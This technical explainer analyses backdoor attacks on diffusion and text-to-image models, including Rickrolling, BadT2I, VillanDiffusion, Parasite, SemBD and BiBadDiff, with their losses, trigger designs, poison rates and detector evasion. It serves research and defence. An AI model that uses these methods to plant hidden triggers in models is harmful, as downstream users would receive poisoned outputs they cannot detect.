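The denoiser predicts plain ε, with no multiple of the trigger, because the extra input already indicates when to generate the hat. The tick for diffusion processes in InviBackdoor's row is therefore correct for the unconditional version but not for this one. The row's tick for text triggers does not fit either, because Li and colleagues hid the trigger in the photograph, and the text is an instruction that the backdoored model ignores.

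The objection also does not apply when the person who planted the backdoor tests for it. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could use the hidden trigger as a watermark. To find out whether someone has copied the model, the owner submits photographs with the trigger and checks for the hat. After 50 queries, the average MSE was 0.022 for the watermarked model and 0.452 for an unrelated one.

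Aiken and colleagues train a model that sometimes produces the attacker's output from ordinary noise, so nobody has to enter a trigger.

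## How does an attack put its trigger in the prompt?

In text-to-image models, attackers can put a trigger in the prompt more easily than in the starting noise, because users supply the prompt themselves. Users type prompts, copy them from websites and let other software rewrite them, and a trigger can enter at any of these points. In Truong and colleagues' table, none of the six attacks that use only text triggers has to change the diffusion processes.

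### Why the forward process can stay the same

A text-to-image denoiser receives the encoded prompt c separately from the noisy image, so the trigger does not have to be in the noise. The ordinary training loss is

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

The prediction with the lowest average error comes from solving the forward formula for ε and inserting the average of the possible clean images:

ε̂ = (xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x̄₀) / √(1 − ᾱₜ), where x̄₀ is the average clean image given xₜ and c

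The prompt changes this average. In heavy noise, x̄₀ is a blurry dog if c encodes "a dog" and a blurry boat if c encodes "a boat", even when the noise is identical. An attacker who wants the model to generate a hat can therefore train it on pictures of hats with triggered prompts and ordinary noise. The average for triggered prompts becomes a hat, while other prompts can keep their usual averages. This attack doesn't need the extra term mₜ · r that BadDiffusion uses in its loss to remove the trigger from the picture, because the picture never contains a trigger.

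The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, write such a layer as

Q = H · W_Q, K = E(prompt) · W_K, V = E(prompt) · W_V

output = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

H contains the U-Net's features for the partly denoised image, E is the text encoder, the three W matrices are learned weights, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1. The prompt affects only K and V, so an attacker can change the encoder's output, as in Rickrolling, or how the U-Net processes that output, as in BadT2I.

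### Rickrolling: changing the text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, attacked the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which is the text half of CLIP. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder and a collection of English sentences, but no pictures, because training compares only encoded texts.

Training starts with two identical copies of the encoder. The teacher, E, stays fixed, while the student, Ẽ, learns the backdoor. The student's loss has two terms:

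L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

L_utility = average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

L_backdoor = average of d(E(y), Ẽ(v with the trigger))

The first term keeps the student's output for an ordinary prompt w close to the teacher's. The second makes the student encode a triggered version of the prompt v the same way the teacher encodes y, a text describing what the attacker wants. For d, Struppek and colleagues used negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two vectors point in the same direction. They set β to 0.1. In most experiments, each training step used 128 ordinary prompts, plus 32 triggered prompts per backdoor.

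Many of the triggers in Struppek and colleagues' attack are homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different computer codes. The Latin o, the Cyrillic о and the Greek ο look almost identical on a screen, but the encoder receives a different input for each. Emojis, acronyms and whole words also work as triggers. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a tool that improves people's prompts and have it insert the trigger.

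The attack comes in two versions. A target prompt attack replaces the entire meaning of the prompt. During training, the attacker changes every Latin o in a sentence to a Cyrillic one, and y is always the same text, such as a description of Rick Astley. A target attribute attack changes only part of the meaning. The attacker swaps a single randomly chosen letter, and y is the original sentence with the word containing that letter replaced by an attribute. The picture keeps its subject but may, for example, become black and white.

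Inserting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card, and changing one character in the prompt was usually enough to activate it. Struppek and colleagues put as many as 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger, and the attacks still worked. To check that the encoder remained useful, they paired it with CLIP's image encoder to label photographs. The clean version labelled 69.8% correctly, and the backdoored versions did only slightly worse.

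The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and attribute attacks sometimes failed on subjects with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities.

Struppek and colleagues did not report a success rate because they considered it a poor fit for this kind of attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later measured a rate of 97.25% in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. They also found an FID of 72.05 on ordinary prompts, compared with 19.08 for the clean model. That is a severe loss of quality, whereas Struppek and colleagues saw no loss. Zhang and colleagues trained their own backdoored encoders, so the settings may have differed, but their result still casts doubt on how well the attack hides from a user who checks FID.

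### BadT2I: changing the denoiser

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents BadT2I, an attack that fine-tunes the U-Net of the same model and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Its usual trigger is a zero-width space at the start of the prompt. This character takes up no room on the screen, but the text encoder still processes it. The attack has three kinds of target.

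The pixel backdoor puts a fixed patch, 128 pixels wide, in the upper left corner of the picture. The attacker pastes the patch into training images, adds the trigger to their captions and uses the ordinary loss:

L_pixel = average of ‖ε − ε̂(patched image with noise, t, caption with trigger)‖²

The object backdoor replaces one thing with another, such as a dog with a cat. The attacker takes pictures of cats, changes "cat" to "dog" in the captions and adds the trigger. The U-Net then learns to copy the prediction that a frozen clean U-Net, written ε̂_clean, makes with the original caption:

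L_object = average of ‖ε̂(cat image with noise, t, "dog" caption with trigger) − ε̂_clean(cat image with noise, t, "cat" caption)‖²

Zhai and colleagues used only 250 pictures of each object, so they had the U-Net copy a clean model because it could otherwise overfit, meaning it would memorise its examples. The style backdoor works similarly on any captioned picture. The clean model receives the caption with a phrase such as "watercolor painting" at the end, and the backdoored model is trained to make the same prediction from the caption with the trigger.

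All three versions add a regularising term, which keeps the U-Net close to the clean one on ordinary captions:

L_reg = average of ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂_clean(xₜ, t, c)‖²

The total loss is λ times the backdoor term plus 1 − λ times the regularising term, with λ set to 0.5. When Zhai and colleagues trained the pixel backdoor without the regularising term, ordinary pictures got worse and the patch was less accurate.

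Training the pixel backdoor took 2,000 steps, which four data-centre graphics cards finished within two hours. The object and style backdoors took 8,000 steps each. The clean model's FID was 12.97.

| Target | FID without the trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: landscape | 13.00 | 97.8% |
| Patch: line drawing of a face | 13.30 | 88.5% |
| Patch: letter M | 13.44 | 98.8% |
| Dog becomes cat | 12.75 | 65.8% |
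| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 12.95 | 73.0% |
| Black-and-white photo | 13.16 | 75.7% |
| Watercolour painting | 13.25 | 60.1% |
| Oil painting | 13.16 | 64.9% |

Quality hardly changed, but the success rates for objects and styles are much lower than those for patches. Zhai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn pixels faster than meanings. The training method also limits success, because a U-Net that copies the clean model's watercolours can't produce better ones. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier to judge success for each kind of backdoor, and the classifiers' mistakes also affect the rates.

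The object backdoor also worked with "puppy," a word that was not in its training captions. A triggered prompt for a puppy produced a kitten, so the U-Net had learned more than how to replace one word with another.

### One prompt in both models

Suppose a Rickrolling model has a Cyrillic o as its trigger and "a bowl of fruit" as its target prompt, and a user enters "a brown dog on a sofa" with the Cyrillic o in "brown". The software splits the prompt into tokens, the short pieces of text that the encoder works with, and the Cyrillic o produces different tokens from a Latin o. The backdoored encoder turns the tokens into nearly the same vectors that a clean encoder would produce for "a bowl of fruit", so hardly any information about the dog reaches the U-Net. The U-Net, which the attack leaves unchanged, computes its keys and values from these vectors and removes noise at every step as it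 would for any bowl of fruit.

The position of the trigger matters because CLIP's text encoder computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. A trigger therefore cannot change the vectors of earlier tokens. For example, a Cyrillic o in "sofa" would not change the vectors for "a brown dog on a". This may be why Struppek and colleagues' pictures sometimes still showed parts of the original prompt, particularly when the trigger was in extra keywords.

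In a BadT2I model that turns dogs into cats, the trigger is a zero-width space at the start of a prompt such as "a brown dog on a sofa". The text encoder is clean, so its vectors still describe a brown dog and a sofa, along with the trigger. Given these vectors, the retrained U-Net predicts roughly the noise that a clean U-Net would predict for "a brown cat on a sofa", so the picture keeps the colour and the sofa. Zhai and colleagues mapped the trigger's influence on such a picture and found it strongest at the cat's nose, whiskers and ears.

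Rickrolling can only produce pictures that the clean U-Net can already make from some text, so it cannot put an exact patch in a corner. BadT2I can teach the U-Net a new image. A backdoored text encoder also works outside the image generator. When Struppek and colleagues put one into an image search engine, searches containing the trigger returned pictures close to the attacker's descriptions. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, and *Tuning Just Enough* examines which of them an attacker must change for each kind of target.

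In the table in Truong and colleagues' survey, Rickrolling and BadT2I have the same entries in every column, although Rickrolling's dataset contains only text. The survey also groups both attacks under the prompt encoder, which BadT2I does not change. Installing a clean text encoder would repair a model attacked with Rickrolling but not one attacked with BadT2I.

It may also explain two conflicting results on how long BadT2I's backdoor lasts under further training. Zhai and colleagues trained a model with the pixel backdoor for another 10,000 steps on ordinary data, and the patch's mean squared error was still only 0.068. Zhang and colleagues found that BadT2I's success rate fell from 65.5% to 12% after just 100 steps, while Rickrolling's fell only from 97.25% to 93.75% after 500. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder, which changes the vectors for every prompt, including those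 with the trigger, and BadT2I's U-Net had learned to respond to the original vectors.

### Forms of text trigger

Text triggers range from single characters to whole scenes. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide earlier triggers into words and sentence structures. Their own attack, SemBD, adds triggers based on meaning. Text triggers can be divided more finely into six forms. EvilEdit, in the fourth row, edits the cross-attention weights directly, and the Invisible Backdoor Attack is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

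| Form | Example | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Odd character | A Cyrillic o or an emoji | Rickrolling |
| Invisible character | A zero-width space | BadT2I |
| Rare word | "mignneko" | VillanDiffusion |
| Ordinary phrase | "I love diffusion", "beautiful cat" | BadT2I, EvilEdit |
| Sentence pattern | "His dog in the yard barked at the man" | Invisible Backdoor Attack |
| Meaning | One particular scene, in any wording | SemBD |

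Odd and invisible characters are rare in English prompts, but someone writing in Russian would constantly activate a backdoor triggered by a Cyrillic o. Software can easily find these triggers by checking character codes, and a program that deletes zero-width spaces before encoding the prompt would disable BadT2I's usual trigger. Struppek and colleagues point out that a search for non-Latin letters would probably miss triggers such as acronyms.

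Ordinary phrases pass such a check but can activate the backdoor when they should not. When Zhai and colleagues first used "I love diffusion" as a trigger, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the words. They solved this by changing the captions in the regularising term. Half of the time they put part of the phrase at the front of the caption, and the other half they put the whole phrase somewhere other than the front. Because the U-Net had to behave normally on these captions, only the complete phrase at the start of a prompt activated the backdoor.

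A sentence pattern contains no fixed word at all. Zhang and colleagues analysed the grammar of prompts from real users and chose patterns that seldom occurred. They had GPT-4o write 1,100 sentences with the chosen pattern, then made ordinary examples from them by adding, deleting or reordering words. As in Rickrolling, a student encoder learned to treat the first group as the target prompt and the second group normally. Changing the order of the words in a triggered sentence was then enough to produce a normal picture. (InviBackdoor has a similar name, but it hides its trigger in noise or photographs.)

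The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, with an FID of 20.82. Three detectors caught at most 3% of the triggered prompts, compared with 64% to 89% for Rickrolling. The grammar helped the prompts avoid detection, but so did a loss term that Zhang and colleagues added, which made the cross-attention patterns of triggered prompts resemble those of ordinary ones. Without it, one detector caught nearly all the triggered prompts. The test sentences came from the same set that GPT-4o had written, so the success rate may be lower for sentences people write themselves.

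A trigger that looks strange to a person can still be hard for software to detect. *STEDiff* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced STEBA, an attack designed to save computation, not to hide its trigger. It found that only some denoising steps matter much for inserting a backdoor, and its method was up to 15 times faster and used 82% less graphics memory. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested STEBA with the trigger "A Object:", which most readers would notice. Four existing detectors classified between 53% and 89% of the prompts correctly, when guessing would get 50%. For the attack BadT2I, they classified between 72% and 99% correctly.

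SemBD uses a prompt's meaning as the trigger. Chen, Jiang and colleagues choose a scene with a particular subject, action, object and setting, and describe it in several ways, for example in the active and the passive voice. The text encoder gives these descriptions similar vectors, so a change to the key and value weights that works for a few of them tends to work for others. They also train the model to respond normally to fragments of the descriptions, so that a partial match doesn't activate the backdoor. The attack succeeded in 100% of their tests. Rewording a prompt stops the Invisible Backdoor Attack, but it doesn't stop SemBD if the prompt still describes the same scene. Users who happen to ask for that scene would activate the backdoor even if their prompt had no unusual character, word or grammar.

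## What changes when the model is conditioned on text or images?

VillanDiffusion, a later attack from the same team as BadDiffusion, uses one set of equations for triggers in the starting noise and in captions. The equations show that a backdoor triggered by the noise works only with certain samplers, but this limit should not apply to caption triggers.

### One objective and two losses

Chou and colleagues start from the objective with a utility term, weighted by η_c, and a specificity term, weighted by η_p. To apply it to many kinds of model, they write the forward process in a general form:

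xₜ = a(t) · x₀ + b(t) · ε

Here a(t) sets how much of the picture remains and b(t) how much noise there is. In a DDPM, a(t) is √ᾱₜ, which falls, and b(t) is √(1 − ᾱₜ), which rises. In a score-based model such as an NCSN, a(t) stays constant and b(t) grows until the noise swamps the picture. Poisoned examples, with target y and trigger image r, follow

x′ₜ = a(t) · y + ρ(t) · r + b(t) · ε

where ρ(t) fades the trigger in. Choosing ρ(t) = 1 − √ᾱₜ for a DDPM gives BadDiffusion's forward process. The loss for image triggers then comes to

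L = η_c · ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖² + η_p · ‖ε + 2/(1 + ζ) · mₜ · r − ε̂(x′ₜ, t)‖²

The multiple mₜ is the same as in BadDiffusion's loss. The new symbol ζ is 1 if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, as DDPM sampling does, and 0 if the sampler is deterministic. Each training example has its own weights of 0 or 1, and the poison rate is the share of examples with η_p = 1.

For caption triggers, the loss is simpler:

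L = η_c · ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² + η_p · ‖ε − ε̂(yₜ, t, c′)‖²

Here yₜ is the target after the ordinary forward process, and c′ encodes the caption with the trigger added at the end. Neither r nor ζ appears. Chou and colleagues set both weights to 1 for every example, so training uses every caption with and without the trigger.

They also derive a loss for image triggers in a text-to-image model, which is the first formula with c added to the denoiser's inputs. But their experiments test image triggers on unconditional models and caption triggers on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

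The caption experiments fine-tuned the U-Net for 50,000 steps with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The text encoder stayed frozen. The experiments tested ten triggers on two captioned collections, one of faces and one of 833 Pokémon pictures. How well a trigger worked depended on how much it changed the encoded caption, measured by the cosine similarity between the encodings with and without the trigger. "Mignneko" changed the encoding a lot in both collections and worked in both. "Anonymous" changed it a lot only for the faces, and it worked badly on the Pokémon. If the two encodings are nearly the same, the U-Net can't distinguish the captions and generates the target about equally often for both.

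### Why BadDiffusion fails with deterministic samplers

The factor 2/(1 + ζ) comes from the two ways of writing the reverse process in continuous time. The stochastic differential equation (SDE) is

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² · s(x, t)] dt + g(t) dw

and the ordinary differential equation (ODE), which has no randomness, is

dx = [f(x, t) − ½ · g(t)² · s(x, t)] dt

Both equations run backwards in time. Here s is the score, f and g come from the noise schedule, and dw is fresh noise. The two equations give the same distribution of pictures at every noise level, but the score has half the weight in the second. The score is the predicted noise times a negative factor, so a deterministic sampler, which follows the second equation, subtracts half as much of the prediction at each step.

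The same prediction of ordinary noise works for both kinds of sampler, because the stochastic sampler subtracts twice as much of it as the deterministic one and then adds some noise back. But it never adds any of the trigger back. Both samplers have to remove the same amount of trigger per step, so the deterministic one needs a prediction that contains twice as much of it. BadDiffusion trains the denoiser to include about 0.50 times the trigger image in its prediction at step 1,000, while a deterministic sampler needs about 1.00.

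DDIM's own update rule gives the same answer. Solving it for the prediction that keeps a poisoned example on course yields a trigger multiple of

(√(1 − ᾱₜ) + √αₜ · √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)) / (1 + √αₜ)

With small steps the two terms in the numerator are almost equal, so the multiple is close to 2mₜ.

Chou and colleagues tested this with DDIM, whose randomness can be set from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as DDPM sampling). They compared BadDiffusion with a VillanDiffusion model trained for deterministic samplers on CIFAR-10, with a stop sign as the trigger, a hat as the target and a poison rate of 20%. A clean model's MSE against the hat is about 0.24.

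| Randomness | BadDiffusion, MSE | VillanDiffusion, MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.000004 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.146 |

(One sentence in the paper has BadDiffusion working at 0 and failing at 1, which contradicts both the measurements and the derivation.)

BadDiffusion tolerates very little mismatch. The variance of the fresh noise grows with the square of the setting, so at a setting of 0.8, ζ is 0.64 and the denoiser should predict 1.22 times BadDiffusion's multiple. That shortfall of about 18% made the attack fail completely. VillanDiffusion's multiple is about 16% too large at a setting of 0.4, but the attack still produced the hat there.

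Three other fast deterministic samplers, UniPC, DPM-Solver and PNDM, gave similar results to DDIM. With them, BadDiffusion's MSE stayed between 0.235 and 0.236, while VillanDiffusion's was at most 0.0001. Someone who downloads a BadDiffusion model and picks one of these samplers to save time unknowingly disables the backdoor, so the attacker has to guess which kind of sampler people will use.

A caption trigger should avoid the problem, because its loss trains the denoiser to predict plain ε, which is the right prediction for both kinds of sampler.

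### What the model category column mixes together

Truong and colleagues' table lists BadDiffusion under DDPM only, and TrojDiff under DDPM and DDIM. DDPM and DDIM differ only in the sampler, whereas an NCSN or a Stable Diffusion model needs its own training. An entry in this column may therefore refer to either the model the attacker can poison or the sampler the user must run afterwards.

VillanDiffusion's row lists DDPM, DDIM, NCSN and SDE. This describes the method fairly, but no single model in the experiment above worked across the whole range. The model trained for DDIM without randomness failed when sampling used as much randomness as a DDPM does. The row also leaves out latent diffusion models and Stable Diffusion, although Chou and colleagues attacked both.

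Some categories are also harder to attack than others. For the DDPM on CIFAR-10, a poison rate of about 10% was enough across nine sampler configurations. On larger pictures of faces, 20% was enough, but FID rose by 25% to 85%. An unconditional latent diffusion model needed 70% before the stop sign reliably produced the hat. For the NCSN, Chou and colleagues had to change the method by adding examples of the trigger alone, so that the model would learn to respond to it without a surrounding photograph. They added 70% as many examples as there were in the training set. The attack then succeeded 70% of the time, and FID rose by 12.7%.

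### When the input is a picture

An unconditional diffusion model has no separate input for a photograph, so in inpainting the damaged photograph has to go in through the noisy picture. VillanDiffusion repeated BadDiffusion's inpainting tests with four deterministic samplers, each run for 50 steps. The trigger was a stop sign and the attacker's target image was a hat. With a poison rate of 20% and the trigger present, the output's mean squared error against the hat was between 0.001 and 0.003 for pictures with added noise or missing lines and about 0.02 for pictures with missing boxes, compared with about 0.3 for a clean model. Without the trigger, the backdoored model's repairs were no worse than a clean model's by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look.

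Image-to-image generation with Stable Diffusion works in a similar way. The software adds noise to the user's picture and denoises the result according to a prompt. A strength setting controls how much noise it adds. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Parasite*, attack this procedure by hiding the target picture itself inside the user's photograph:

x′ = IDCT(DCT(x) + λ · f(x, y))

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the photograph x as a sum of wave patterns. The function f encodes the target y as small changes to some of these patterns, and λ sets the strength of the changes. IDCT then turns the patterns back into pixels. Hiding data in a picture like this is called steganography.

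The altered photograph then goes through the ordinary forward process, but the denoiser has to predict

ε_y = ε + √ᾱₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · (x′ − y)

Putting this prediction into the sampler's estimate of the clean image gives exactly y. The denoiser has learned to treat every difference between the photograph and the target as noise. Parasite changes the dataset and the loss but not the forward process. No image-trigger attack in Truong and colleagues' table has this combination.

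Because the trigger contains the target, the attacker can choose a new target after training. Chen, Pan and colleagues trained on a fixed picture of a hat, on letters and on Chinese characters, using 20,000 generated pictures as clean data. The hat appeared in 99.1% of attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Attacks using Chinese characters succeeded 98.1% of the time when the characters were in the training data and 97.6% when they were new. A poison rate of 5% and a single pass through the data were enough for the attack to work, and FID hardly changed. At a poison rate of 45%, the model sometimes produced no picture.

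The hiding strength λ worked best at 0.05. At 0.25 the hidden shape was easy to see, and at 0.01 the pictures from clean inputs got much worse, perhaps because the model was trained to produce different outputs from photographs it could hardly distinguish.

The user's strength setting matters as much as the sampler does for BadDiffusion. At a strength of 0.2 the target was clear, at 0.4 and 0.6 it blended with the background, and above 0.8 the output looked like a normal picture, presumably because the added noise hides such a faint pattern. A user who asks for a large change to a photograph may therefore avoid the backdoor by accident.

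Image-editing models take a photograph as a separate input. InstructPix2Pix, which builds on Stable Diffusion, edits a photograph according to a written instruction such as "change the church to a mosque". Its denoiser receives a compressed copy of the photograph along with the encoded instruction. An attacker can put a trigger in the photograph and use the ordinary loss to train the model to output a target picture, as in the editing version of InviBackdoor.

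*Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses existing watermarking programs to put an invisible mark in the photograph, at a poison rate of 10%. With a program called StegaStamp, the attack succeeded only 62.4% of the time when the model was trained on the ordinary loss alone. Adding a second term, the squared pixel difference between the target and the model's current estimate of the finished picture, raised success to 95.6%. Using only the second term gave 95.8% but damaged ordinary editing.

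The backdoor's success also depended on the watermark. StegaStamp's watermark changed the compressed photograph the most and worked best, while VINE's, the least visible by every measure, succeeded only 55.2% of the time. The denoiser receives the photograph only after compression, so a trigger has to survive that step, however hard it is for people to see. The StegaStamp backdoor also worked in 85% of cases after JPEG compression, but in only 2% after the photograph was rotated.

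An image trigger can also be a property of the whole picture. *Gungnir* (2025) uses the style of the input picture as its trigger, much as SemBD uses the meaning of a prompt.

### When the prompt and the picture both contain triggers

An attacker can put triggers in both the image and the text given to an editing model. *TrojanEdit* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found early signs that combining them neither strengthens the attack nor makes the backdoor require both triggers. On four editing models, five kinds of image trigger succeeded between 50% and 72% of the time on average, and three kinds of text trigger between 90% and 92%. Models trained with both learned mostly one. The abstract says this is often the image trigger, but the body of the paper says it is typically the text trigger, which fits the paper's figures better.

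Guo and colleagues argue that the input with larger gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, suppresses the other until its influence vanishes. Their proof shows only that the weaker input's share stays below a constant less than 1, not that it vanishes. As a remedy, they divide the text gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes and multiply the image gradient by the same ratio. As written, this swaps the sizes instead of making them equal, but they report success above 90% with the combined triggers.

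*When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) measures how much each trigger contributes when an attacker trains triggers into several inputs. Only some of the triggers end up controlling the output, an effect the paper calls backdoor modality collapse.

They fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix with LoRA on CelebA faces, using three pairs of triggers from VillanDiffusion: a white box with "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee". Clean examples paired a photograph with a caption instead of an editing instruction, and the model had to reproduce the photograph. Joint poisoning used one group of poisoned examples, all with both triggers. Separate poisoning used three groups of equal size: one with the text trigger, one with the image trigger and one with both. The poison rates were 1%, 5% and 10%, but under separate poisoning each rate applied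 to each group, so a rate of 10% means that the attacker altered 30% of the data.

After training, they generated pictures with no trigger, the image trigger, the text trigger and both. They scored each output by its CLIP similarity to the target minus its CLIP similarity to the correct clean output. Write v(∅), v(I), v(T) and v(IT) for the four scores. The contribution of each trigger is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what a player adds to a team over the orders in which the players could join. With two triggers, it is

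φ_I = ½ · [v(I) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v(IT) − v(T)]

φ_T = ½ · [v(T) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v(IT) − v(I)]

Wang and colleagues call these values trigger modality attribution. They add up to v(IT) − v(∅), the whole effect of the two triggers together. A second measure, cross-trigger interaction, compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

interaction = v(IT) − v(I) − v(T) + v(∅)

Here are two invented cases:

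| | Text dominates | Both triggers needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| v(I) | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| v(T) | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| v(IT) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Image attribution φ_I | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Text attribution φ_T | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Interaction | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the image trigger raises the score by 0.1 on its own and by 0 when the text trigger is already present, so its attribution is the average, 0.05. The text trigger raises the score by 0.9 on its own and by 0.8 when the image trigger is already present, so its attribution is 0.85. A true two-key backdoor would look like the second case, with equal attributions and a large positive interaction.

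The measured values all resemble the first case. Each cell gives the results for poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

| Triggers | Poisoning | Image attribution | Text attribution | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box, "mignneko" | Separate | 0.009 / 0.006 / 0.034 | 0.96 / 0.97 / 0.89 | −0.019 / −0.009 / −0.067 |
| White box, "mignneko" | Joint | 0.005 / 0.005 / 0.004 | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.97 | −0.006 / −0.009 / −0.010 |
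| Eyeglasses, "anonymous" | Separate | 0.111 / 0.120 / 0.140 | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.75 | −0.201 / −0.217 / −0.146 |
| Eyeglasses, "anonymous" | Joint | 0.093 / 0.106 / 0.107 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.182 / −0.219 / −0.215 |
| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | Separate | 0.004 / 0.004 / 0.005 | 0.97 / 0.93 / 0.96 | −0.011 / −0.009 / −0.011 |
| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | Joint | 0.005 / 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.98 / 1.00 / 1.00 | −0.009 / −0.010 / −0.010 |

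Text attributions ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 and image attributions from 0.004 to 0.14. The interaction between the text and image triggers was negative in all 18 settings, which Wang and colleagues interpret as redundancy or interference.

The figures suggest that the two triggers are redundant. Adding half the interaction to the image attribution gives the image trigger's effect when the text trigger is present, and subtracting half gives its effect alone. For eyeglasses with joint poisoning at 5%, the effect is 0.22 alone and almost exactly zero when the text trigger is present. In 17 of the 18 settings, adding the image trigger to the text trigger changed the score by about 0.01 or less, because the text trigger had already produced the target.

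The joint results are more surprising because the text trigger alone was enough to produce the target, even though every poisoned example contained both triggers. An attacker who wanted a backdoor that required both triggers would have ended up with an ordinary text backdoor that anyone could activate from the prompt.

Models can learn image triggers on their own, though less reliably than text triggers. When Wang and colleagues trained models with only image triggers, these succeeded between 61% and 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for text triggers. They suggest that text may give stronger and more consistent gradients, so that training settles on it as a shortcut, or that the model may discard fine detail in the image input because it is harder to align with the text. The shortcut explanation fits joint poisoning, where the text trigger predicts the target perfectly. It is less convincing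 for separate poisoning, where a third of the poisoned examples had only an image trigger, so their text offered no shortcut.

These results make two ticks under "trigger type" hard to interpret. In VillanDiffusion's row, the ticks stand for separate versions of the attack. For a model trained with both triggers, they could mean that either trigger works, that both are necessary, or that one does nothing. A high success rate with both triggers present doesn't show which of these is true, so researchers would have to test each trigger alone before ticking its column.

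All of Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from one model and one set of faces. Their clean task may also have put image triggers at a disadvantage, because a model that learns to copy its input photograph also learns to copy a white box or a pair of glasses. All three image triggers covered only part of the picture.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of models that take images and text and answer in text, suggests that the last point matters. When its attacks combined both kinds of trigger, the text trigger usually dominated here too. But image triggers used alone varied widely in how often they worked. At a poison rate of about 1%, a small patch never made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer, while a pattern blended into the image did so 97.3% of the time, close to the 100% for text. On Qwen2.5-VL, the blended pattern succeeded only 64.3% of the time.

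## Can an attacker succeed by poisoning the training data alone?

Truong and colleagues' table lists three attacks, BiBadDiff, BAGM and SBD, that require changing only the training dataset. In their VillanDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues wrote that "traditional data poisoning does not work with diffusion models". This is consistent with the table if their statement applies only to triggers in the starting noise.

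An attacker can plant a trigger in the prompt by poisoning the training data alone, because the data includes captions. If the attacker adds pictures with misleading captions, the model learns to link a prompt to the attacker's chosen output through the ordinary training loss. The attacker cannot put a trigger in the starting noise this way, because that noise is not part of the training data.

The caption attack in VillanDiffusion needs only poisoned data. An attacker could get the same loss by adding the target picture to the dataset, paired with captions that end in the trigger, without changing the training. The ticks for loss function and diffusion processes in VillanDiffusion's row therefore apply only to the version with image triggers.

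The reason Chou and colleagues gave is that a diffusion model learns the score of the data distribution instead of the distribution itself. But the score depends on the distribution, so poisoned data changes it too. Suppose a share s of the training pictures with caption c are poisoned. The model then trains on the mixture

p(x | c) = (1 − s) · p_clean(x | c) + s · p_poisoned(x | c)

A model that learned the score of this mixture perfectly would generate an image like the poisoned ones with probability s when given the prompt c.

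### BiBadDiff: wrong captions and a pattern

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the BadNets method, a 2017 attack on classifiers, also works on diffusion models. They chose a target class, such as garbage trucks, added a pattern to some pictures of other things, and captioned those pictures "A photo of a garbage truck". They did not change the real pictures of garbage trucks, the loss or the forward process.

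They trained a DDPM from scratch on CIFAR-10, with deer as the target class. They also fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.4 for two other datasets. ImageNette has ten classes of photographs, and the target was garbage trucks. Caltech15 has 15 classes with 200 pictures each, and the target was binoculars. The pattern was either a black-and-white square a tenth the size of the picture or a faint Hello Kitty over the whole picture.

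Pan and colleagues call the pattern the trigger, as in BadNets, but here it appears in the model's output and users never enter it. An ordinary prompt for a garbage truck activates the backdoor, which therefore affects everyone who asks for a picture of one.

With a poison rate of 10% on ImageNette, Pan and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from the target prompt and sorted them with separately trained classifiers:

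- 54.0% had the pattern and showed something other than a garbage truck.
- 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern.
- 0.5% showed the wrong thing without the pattern.
- 26.1% were normal pictures of garbage trucks.

Prompts for other classes gave normal results. FID on ImageNette ranged from 22.88 to 22.94 across both patterns, compared with 22.91 for a model trained on clean data.

### Why the pattern spreads

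The pattern appeared in 73.4% of the generated pictures, far more than the poison rate of 10%. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. The comparison with the poison rate exaggerates the effect, however, because all the poisoned pictures have the same caption. Pan and colleagues also give the share of pictures with that caption that contain the pattern:

s = p · N_other / (p · N_other + N_target)

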